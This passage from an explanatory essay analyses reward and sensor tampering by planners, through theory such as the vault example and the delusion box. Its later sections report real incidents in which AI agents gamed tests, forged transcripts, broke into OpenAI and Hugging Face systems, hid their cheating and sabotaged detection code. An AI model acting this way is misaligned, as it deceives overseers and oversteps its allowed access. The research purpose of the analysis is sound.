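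Here ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are successive forecast states, g is the small network's estimate of the summed actions, and s(aₜ) is the actual sum in the plan. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus λ × r(a), where the weight λ sets the size of the penalty. If the predictor wrongly assigns an adversarial plan a lower cost than a working one, the working plan still ranks higher as long as the adversarial plan's penalty exceeds its own by more than the gap in predicted costs. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan, as long as it changes the ranking enough to put a working plan first.

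The table shows the seven combinations that had lost many solved problems. LeWM and JEPA-WM are other published predictors, and Reacher is a task with a jointed arm. CEM is the cross-entropy method. MPPI averages the candidates, weighting each by its score, as Bakshi and Bose's planner did.

| Predictor and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
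| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the check did better than stopping the search at its best round (56%) or penalising disagreement among five predictors (61%). It came close to the 82% achieved with the corrected data. On Wall and Cube, it added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

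It helped little on Reacher, where the effects of the joint forces don't simply add up within a block. It also didn't significantly improve the six combinations that had lost few problems. Success fell in five of those, in one case from 67% to 52%, so Tian and colleagues advise leaving such planners unchanged.

The check tests whether a forecast is consistent with the planned actions, not whether it is true. A forecast in which the agent walks through a wall at normal speed could pass, because the forecast movement would match the planned movement. The check also can't catch a bad plan that really does produce the good readings forecast for it, because that forecast is correct.

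Liu and colleagues kept the search close to recorded behaviour. A generator trained on recorded trajectories proposes plans. The planner improves each plan with five small gradient steps, with a penalty for straying from the original proposal, and uses the predictor to choose among the results. Average success in the maze rose from 68% to 89%, with about one twenty-sixth of the computation.

### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

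*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether any imperfect model can be safe to optimise. Let T be the real environment and T′ a learned model of it, and let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

This is the definition of a hackable pair of rewards, with models in place of rewards. The earlier proof doesn't apply to models, because expected reward is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the probabilities of moving between states.

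The new proof compares the two models' gradients at each policy, meaning the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest under each model. If the directions differ at some policy, a small change to it raises expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the models rank all policies alike. So when the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a learned model either ranks them all correctly, gives them all the same value, or is exploitable. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

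This result is less serious than it sounds, because the two policies in a reversed pair can be almost identical and differ only slightly in value. A planner that confuses them then loses almost nothing. A fixed list of plans is again an exception, because a sufficiently accurate model will rank the plans correctly if their true values all differ.

To separate small reversals from large ones, the paper adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both differences in value exceed it. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and also the most points a policy can earn. Let δ be the largest error, over all situations and actions, in the probability that the learned model gives to any set of next states. No reversal larger than ε is possible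 if the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a tolerance of one point and a δ of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.0001, so a horizon about nine times as long needs 100 times the accuracy.

The paper's proof that this limit is exact uses an example that can be pictured as a robot on a ledge. The robot earns a point for every step it stays up. One button is safe, and each press of the other has a 1% chance of making the robot fall for good. The learned model swaps the two buttons, but its forecast for a single step is never off by more than one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the risky button earns 10 points instead of 11. With an effective horizon of 100, it earns about 50 instead of 100.

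A reversal counts only if both differences exceed ε, so the definition alone would miss a model that ranks a much worse policy slightly ahead of a better one. But the proof shows that, within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε, so the policy it ranks first is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

The formula is hard to apply to a real predictor. It assumes a finite number of states, and δ is the worst error in any state, including those the planner never visits. A predictor that is completely wrong in one state has a δ of 1, which reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps.

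### Planners that exploited little

Some planners work well with imperfect predictors. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where the planner had to swing up a two-link pendulum. The differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the forecasts were short enough to stay accurate and that replanning at every step corrected some of the errors.

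Their search was also light. It started from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improved each with a single gradient step. This took 75 evaluations of the predictor per action, compared with 120,000 for a standard cross-entropy planner. On some other tasks, planning further ahead or taking more gradient steps made results worse.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested much heavier searches on a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. Predicted returns were about 2 to 2.6 points too high for every planner. Younger expected some overestimation because training had deliberately fitted the value estimate towards the better outcomes in the data. An equal overestimate for every plan does no harm. A gradient-based planner that started from a sampled plan overestimated returns no more than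 planners that only sampled, but this comparison can't rule out that all the planners exploited the model's errors.

Younger also gave the sampling planners 128 times as many candidates. There was no collapse like the one on Wall, and average returns rose in three of four comparisons. But on the easier of two tasks, the cross-entropy planner touched a hazard in 26% of episodes, up from 18%.

Replanning can reduce the harm from exploitation without removing it. Under the standard replanning procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds, Tian and colleagues' planner solved 88% of problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. On Cube, however, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

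Short forecasts also have a drawback when the goal is distant, as Alrasheed and colleagues showed with their exact simulator. With a learned predictor and five-step forecasts, their planner reached distant goals in 23% of episodes without replanning and 30% with it. Forecasting all the way to the goal raised this to 47%, even though errors had more steps to build up. With short forecasts and nearby subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration, the planner succeeded in 76% of episodes.

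### Seeing an action and imposing it

A predictor can mislead a planner even when its statistics are exactly right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that a prize follows whenever somebody opens box 1 or box 2.

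Now suppose a system that doesn't know where the prize is uses this model to choose a box. Whichever box it considers, the model forecasts a prize with certainty, but the real chance is one half. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice of box, the two forecasts are

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

where each sum runs over the two possible locations. The notation do(a) means that somebody imposes the action from outside. In the first line, seeing the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. In the second, the system's own choice reveals nothing, so each location keeps its original probability of one half.

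In the prize game both boxes look equally good, so the mistake makes the system overconfident but doesn't change its choice. The same mistake can lead to a worse plan, as in this version of the vault example with invented numbers. Suppose a thief is outside on 10 nights in 100. The guards can see the street and lower a shutter only when they see the thief. A lowered shutter stops the thief 80% of the time, and a raised one never does. The planner has the guards' log but can't see the street.

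| Shutter | Nights in the log | Diamond safe in the log | Diamond safe if the planner always does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Lowered | 10 | 80% | 98% |

A raised shutter looks safer in the log because the guards raised it only on safe nights. A planner that relies on the log will leave the shutter up and lose the diamond on 10 nights in 100 instead of 2. More records of the same guards would not correct this error, and a test on held-out nights would not reveal it, because the log's percentages are already correct for nights when the guards decide.

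The mistake can affect later actions too. If the system treats the shutter it raised as evidence that the street is clear, it may then switch off the alarm. Ortega and colleagues' rule is that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what and, in the vault, what happens when a thief meets a raised shutter, which the log never records.

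The two kinds of forecast agree if the predictor's input includes everything relevant that the guards saw, and Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often contain enough of this information. They also agree if the recorded actions didn't depend on anything hidden, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's randomly played games. Recordings of a person steering a robot may meet neither condition, because the operator can often see more of the room than the robot's camera records.

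Ortega and colleagues point out that the same mistake affects systems that choose actions by how often they accompany a desired result. The diamond was safe on 98 nights in the log, and the shutter was up on 90 of them. A system that copied what the guards did on safe nights would therefore raise the shutter 92% of the time.

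## Why can accurate predictions still lead a planner to tamper with its sensors?

A perfect predictor would not stop the vault's planner from choosing the screen, and better prediction can cause this choice. Suppose the planner compares the lock-down, which scores 0.95, with 100 ways of putting a screen in front of the camera. In 99 of them, the screen ends up crooked or badly lit, and the footage scores 0.10. In the other, the screen lines up perfectly, and the footage scores 0.99. A weak predictor that can't tell the 100 apart gives each of them their average score, about 0.11, so the planner chooses the lock-down. A better predictor identifies the one that works, so the planner chooses it. The achieved score rises from 0.95 to 0.99, while the true value falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

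The weak predictor in this example was right on average, and its only flaw was that its forecasts were too coarse. Making such forecasts finer never lowers the planner's expected achieved score, because the best plan in a group scores at least as well as the group's average. However, finer forecasts can lower the true value.

To produce this failure, the predictor must be accurate beyond ordinary footage. The owners' recordings probably contain no screens, so it would have to work out the effect of one from what it has learned about light and cameras. The risk therefore grows with general competence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar change in systems trained with rewards. A simple system may only associate high reward with doing what people want, while one that understands the world better can work out other ways to get the reward. Metoyer (2026),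 in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump. This is indirect evidence for tampering, because those rewards were badly specified.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that makes this possible. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent:

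o = d(o_real)

At the start, d leaves the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four theoretical agents, which differ in what they maximise. Each agent weighs up every environment that a computer program could generate and plans perfectly, which no real machine could do.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. It first has to be confident enough that a box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box earns at least p on average. Honest work earns at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that it earns the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

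p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 95% if honest work earns 0.95 and 83% if it earns 0.80, so an agent with a harder task needs less certainty before tampering.

The *goal-seeking agent* succeeds when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. The box can start displaying the required observations immediately. If three observations are enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

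The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids relying on the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing new about the world behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it would guard the vault poorly, because it might let a thief in to find out what happens.

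Of the other three agents, the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simple case where the only possible replacement is a program that earns no reward, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that only aims to keep its code intact. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the only remaining danger is losing the program that operates it. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments rather than formal theorems.

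### The path through the sensor

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause something if it can do so and that thing raises its reward. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward.

Let A₁ be an action, S₂ the state of the world that follows, O₂ the observation and R₂ the reward. A further variable, Θ₂, describes how the observation depends on the features that matter to the task. Two chains lead from the action to the reward:

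A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The lock-down works through the upper chain. It keeps the diamond in the room, so the camera shows the diamond and the footage scores well. The screen works through the lower chain, because it makes the footage independent of the diamond. If a planner scores only the forecast of O₂, the score does not depend on which chain produced the footage. One proposed repair is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations.

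If no chain in the diagram passes through the sensor, the agent has no instrumental goal to interfere with it. But a chain through the sensor shows only that such a goal is possible, since the influence might be too weak to matter or might lower the reward. Designers also have to decide which changes to Θ are acceptable. When a robot turns its head, it changes how its view depends on the objects around it, and Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering only if the change goes beyond the intended range.

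Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which an agent can push a diamond and a rock. The agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of a goal area. Whenever it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. To do the task as intended, the agent steps up, then right, and stops. But it earns the most reward by collecting fake diamonds until all four visible squares show one (a fifth would clear them all), and then walking to the goal area. The analysis covers what an optimal agent would do, but not how easily a trained agent would discover this strategy.

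### When tampering wins

A planner tampers if the tampering plan has the highest predicted score among the plans it compares. Let h be the score of the best honest plan, t the score of a tampering plan that works, and q the chance that it works. If a failed attempt scores 0, an accurate predictor gives the tampering plan a score of q × t, so tampering wins when

q × t > h

As thieves improve, the lock-down stops fewer of them and its score falls, but the screen's score stays at 0.99 because its picture looks the same however skilled the thieves are.

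| Score of the lock-down | Lead of a screen that always works | How reliable the screen must be to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 81% |

Tampering therefore becomes more attractive as the honest task gets harder, and a fixed penalty does not solve this problem. If the owners could recognise the screen and subtract 0.10 from its score, the lock-down would win against today's thieves, by 0.95 to 0.89. But the screen would win once the lock-down's score fell to 0.80.

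Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version for agents that make many decisions in a row. (*Wireheading* is an older word for an agent's interference with its own reward.) Suppose a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while no honest action earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. Later rewards again shrink by a factor of γ at each step. An agent that always tampers then collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, while an agent that acts honestly once and then does as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r for any γ. The proof depends on tampering always being available and always working, and a guard who checks the camera could make that assumption false.

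They also trained two small language models to answer questions and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward on a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an external measure instead. Self-grades for summaries were 0.92 too high when they affected the reward and still about 0.55 too high when they did not, so the reward was not the only cause of the inflated grades.

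A high score makes no difference if the planner never considers the plan. Suppose one plan in a million tampers successfully and the planner draws n plans at random. The chance that it finds at least one such plan is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Plans compared | Chance of finding a tampering plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

So a system can pass many tests with a small search, then tamper almost every time once its owners give it more computing power. The proportion of plans that tamper depends on how many steps tampering takes. If there are ten possible commands at each step and tampering requires a particular sequence of six, a random plan will tamper one time in a million, and requiring a seventh command would make it one in ten million.

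The cross-entropy method shifts its sampling towards plans that score well, so these figures are only a guide to its behaviour. It finds tampering sooner if partial tampering improves the score, as dimming the lights might do by hiding an intruder. If a half-raised screen spoils the picture and lowers the score, the method tends to move away from plans that would have led to a fully raised screen.

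Learning agents can also tamper when completing the task would earn more reward. Metoyer trained agents on a grid puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a bonus for relieving three artificial needs, such as the need to explore, and one easy action reset all three at once. The bonus could never exceed 0.75 in an episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more in total than any failure could. The best plans used the reset once or twice and still solved the puzzle. Yet agents with the reset action continued to behave almost randomly and learned to solve the puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. After Metoyer began deducting 0.1 points for each reset, agents learned to solve the puzzle in every run. A perfect planner would have solved it even without the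 deduction, so the calculation of when tampering earns more reward can understate the danger for systems that learn by trial and error.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that sufficiently advanced agents would probably interfere with their reward, with catastrophic results. Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

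The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has experienced. In the *distal* model, reward is the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will discard the distal model and start to maximise the number the camera reads.

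One of the six assumptions behind this conclusion is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what earns points. The assumption is plausible for agents that must learn new tasks as they go, but much less plausible for a system that repeats one narrow task.

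The agent must also plan rationally when uncertain, and recognise when information is worth the score it gives up to get it. Suppose tampering would raise its daily score from 0.80 to 0.99, the agent thinks tampering has a 1% chance of working, and testing this means losing one day's score. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 for each remaining day, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than about 420 days left. Cohen doesn't consider rational planning inevitable, as he has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't plan this way, but he expects ordinary progress to produce it.

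Another assumption is that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the distal model. Cohen accepts that a chess program probably would, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The owners could press a button to mark tampered rewards as invalid, but the agent could then adopt the theory that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button.

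The agent must also be able to experiment without losing much reward. This is usually possible for an inventive agent with many possible actions and a long future, but not for one that cares only about the next few rewards. Cohen therefore proposes short horizons as one safeguard.

The last two assumptions, which turn tampering into a catastrophe, are that the agent can gain lasting control over its reward and that it can beat people who try to stop it. An agent that can only move chess pieces probably can't gain such control. Cohen suggests that the same may be true of an agent sealed in a room with its operator, if it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. If both assumptions hold, the agent has a reason to spend every available resource on protecting its reward, since each extra defence makes a loss slightly less likely. In its announcement of the paper, the University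 of Oxford describes the result as a competition for energy that would leave people none for growing food.

The final assumption is hard to test, because it concerns agents that don't exist yet. In the interview, Cohen says that an agent unable to take over would have little to gain from visible tampering, because people would shut it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the prospect of tampering later would give an agent reasons to deceive people and preserve itself in the meantime.

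Tampering in the vault requires much less than this, only an accurate predictor and a large enough search. The predictor was built to forecast footage, so from the start the planner optimises for what the camera shows. It doesn't need to discard a distal model or run an experiment. It also doesn't need to defeat its owners, because they see a diamond on the screen and have no reason to switch anything off.

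### Agents that need their own sensors

An agent that blinds its sensors may lose information that it needs later. Everitt and colleagues show this in their diagram as a chain from the observation, through the agent's next action, to a later reward. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the view clear if it shares a camera with its scorer, but if they have separate cameras, it can cover the scorer's and leave its own uncovered.

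The strength of this reason depends on what the agent still needs to see. Suppose the vault's planner works for ten days with a shared camera. If it puts up the screen, there is a 1% chance each night that a guard takes the screen down, after which the blinded planner scores 0. The screen earns an average of about 9.47 points over the ten days. The honest option, a lock-down that scores 0.95 a day, earns 9.5, so the planner slightly prefers it. Against better thieves, the lock-down earns only 8 points, and the planner strongly prefers the screen.

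A planner loses nothing by covering its camera if it doesn't need to look again. In Christiano and colleagues' original vault, the system chooses all its actions at once, so it has no later decisions that depend on the camera. The planner could also cover only the part of the view that shows the pedestal, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent overwrites its reward and leaves the rest of its observation unchanged.

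### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Alex Turner raised a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He addressed training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, by making the behaviour that preceded a reward more likely. A robot rewarded for chasing thieves away develops a habit of spotting and chasing them. It may later learn that a button controls its reward, but training has never strengthened a habit of pressing it. An interviewer on the podcast Hear This Idea compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which doesn't require any dog to know what the breeder is looking for.

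Cohen replies that an agent can hardly become far better than people at earning reward across many new tasks without trying to earn it. In an unfamiliar game, the agent has to treat something it observes, such as the on-screen score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. People evolved under selection for having descendants but mostly don't pursue that aim, which seems to support Turner. Cohen answers that evolution works slowly and only on situations that have already occurred, while a training algorithm with a world model can also test policies in imagined situations.

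Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that every trained system seeks reward. It is weaker for the vault's planner, which is designed to seek a high predicted score, whatever habits its parts acquired in training. Trial-and-error training can strengthen tampering only after the agent has tried it, so designers can keep the sensors out of reach while the agent learns. A planner can choose tampering without any experience of it, because it can predict the results of plans that nobody has tried.

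Habits can still limit which actions a planner considers. A planner that only chooses among an existing controller's proposals, as in Alrasheed and colleagues' system, can't select tampering that the controller never proposes. Dreamer 4 falls between the two cases because it learned its habits inside a world model's forecasts. If the policy tampered with a sensor in a forecast and the reward model gave the result a high score, training could reinforce the tampering even if it had never happened in reality.

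## Do present AI systems tamper with how they are measured?

The SmartVault is hypothetical, but AI developers do give language models long tasks and score the results automatically. A model doing such a task, called an *agent*, writes out its reasoning, issues a command to a computer, reads the result and continues. The log of these steps is its *transcript*. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside investigators caught many agents cheating on tests. Some agents exploited weaknesses in a test. Some tampered in the strict sense, by altering the test or the record of their work. Others looked for information about the scorer, which doesn't change any measurement but can make tampering easier.

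### Gaming a weak test

In October 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, released a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model tried to bypass or ignore the limits of its task without being told to misbehave. One agent, asked to make a model-training program run faster, skipped the training and submitted a copy of the reference model as its result. Another trained a model on answers it had written itself, which the instructions forbade.

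METR found these cases by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having a model flag some transcripts. People then reviewed every case. METR also looked for models that deliberately underperformed without being told to, but found none.

Reviewing transcripts by hand is slow, so METR tested whether other models could do it. The best of these monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. If one run in 100 involved cheating, such a monitor would correctly flag eight or nine of every 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 50.

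A cheat can spread quickly when agents share their work. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes a study in which Google DeepMind told 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements without cheating. After 57 minutes they had solved 37. One agent then found that it could get a proof past the automatic checker by redefining the notation. Proofs that passed went into a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Some agents saw the false proofs pass and concluded that the threatened penalty for cheating was a bluff. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected, but nobody was monitoring the channel for reporting problems.

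This case is hard to classify for the same reason as the fake diamond. The checker worked properly on what the agents submitted, but it would have accepted the proof even if the original statement had been false.

### Altering the test or its record

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a case very similar to the screen in front of the vault's camera. Luu asked an agent which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change, and Luu asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Still suspicious, Luu repeated the test by hand and found that the agent had filmed an artificial browser set up to produce this result. The agent had blamed the wrong change, and it could have made an equally convincing video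 for any other change. This is only one anecdote, but a less suspicious user would have accepted the video.

The largest documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), there are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some of them appear to be impossible.

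METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had improvised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task by working out the flags without using the flaws.

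The agents doubted that a correct flag would be enough. They inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that a model would read each transcript to check how the agent had obtained its flag. Groups of agents therefore tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own transcripts and interfere with the grading. They got furthest with the transcripts, where some agents could make the log show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts. The ones it noticed were all small tests, but it warns that more sophisticated fakes would be harder to detect.

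OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool, so they would have passed with the flags alone. OpenAI also writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and expected that a grading model would have read the same kind of transcript. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders use a separate log.

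On July 19, agents went further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, according to the technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes a fuller account from OpenAI, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Changing the settings alters the test itself, so it is a clearer case of tampering than the trial substitutions in the transcripts. A security tool exposed the intrusion by flagging unusual activity.

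*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. Models left themselves instructions to conceal their cheating. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written instructions for itself to use later, including directions to ignore messages from developers. Another model could not find the earnings data it needed, so it made the numbers up. If the user sees only the finished report, this is tampering too, because the report would look complete whatever the real earnings were.

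### Looking for the scorer

About 700 of the ExploitGym agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they broke into servers and reached private data. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions. METR's explanation fits the agents' situation better, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, and they could produce the flags anyway. However, METR's evidence is weaker because there was so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

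Learning about a scorer raises q, the chance that a later attempt at tampering will work, even though it doesn't change what the scorer reports. The earlier condition for tampering, q × t > h, may explain why hard tasks led to so much of this activity. On an impossible task, the honest score h is 0, so any chance of successful tampering is enough. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

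Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scoring. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument requires an agent that will give up some reward to find out whether tampering works. These agents did something similar, except that other agents stood to benefit from what they learned. Agents that recruited volunteers for such tests looked for those that were unlikely to pass anyway.

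OpenAI discovered the attack while investigating the July 19 alert, not from the test scores. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. An earlier alert, on June 27, had led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call decided that the run didn't need to stop.

### What training rewards

Part of this behaviour came from training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs and comparing outputs. The agent broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack, as we would expect from Turner's account of training.

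In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick tampered with the testing program, making it report success without completing the tests.

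The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sometimes sabotaged the code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them by itself.

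### How often it happens

The available rates describe very different groups:

| What the system did | How often | Group measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed or ignored task limits (MALT) | 103 of 10,919 transcripts | A collection that METR built partly by searching for bad behaviour and partly by prompting it |
| Used the false proofs (Google DeepMind) | 14 of 100 agents | One run, in which 62 agents never noticed the trick |
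| Showed clear interest in altering transcripts (ExploitGym) | At least 20% of about 1,300 transcripts | Agents that used the message board |
| Altered part of a transcript (ExploitGym) | About 7% of the same transcripts | Agents that used the message board |
| Sabotaged code for detecting cheating (Anthropic) | 12% of attempts | A model that had learned to cheat in training |

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, as METR says of MALT. The 103 cases are probably not all the cheating in the collection either. Nobody reviewed 8,229 of the transcripts that METR presumes to be harmless, and METR estimates that 6% of them, or about 490, are mislabelled, though many of those may contain some behaviour other than cheating.

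The two ExploitGym rates leave out most of the agents in the test, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands and only about 1,200 used the board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI's product instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more, measured from an unusually high starting point.

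The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Tampering by current agents is therefore well established, although how often it happens in everyday work remains unclear.

### From agents to planners

These agents are trained policies that reason in text. Unlike the vault's planner, which is designed to seek a high reading, they picked up that tendency in training, so different training might remove it.

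Both kinds of system can try many possible actions, and both are scored on readings. The ExploitGym agents also used a written description to work out how a check they had never encountered might operate, and planned how to defeat it. This only partly supports the claim that a capable system can plan tampering it has never tried, because training had already rewarded related tricks.

Investigators could also learn what many of the agents were aiming at, because those agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. A planner that compares forecasts leaves only its plans and their scores, without a written explanation. Even written reasoning can be incomplete. Google found that when it accidentally penalised a model's reasoning for shortcuts, the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention more than tripled.

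Direct evidence would have to come from an experiment in which a planner with a learned predictor can either do a task or make the camera show that it was done. A second sensor, kept out of the planning, would need to record what really happened. Tampering would show up as a large R − U with P − R close to 0. The experimenters should also block the route to tampering and see whether the planner then completes the task, because a planner that can't do the task didn't choose tampering over doing it. Repeating the experiment with better predictors and longer searches could test whether tampering becomes more common, as the earlier calculations suggest.

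## How far do additional sensors help?

The screen beats the lock-down because the score depends on only one camera. Suppose the vault's owners add more cameras, a microphone and a scale under the pedestal, and count a plan as successful only if every reading looks right. Fooling one camera is then not enough, and each independent sensor adds another reading that a tampering plan has to fake.

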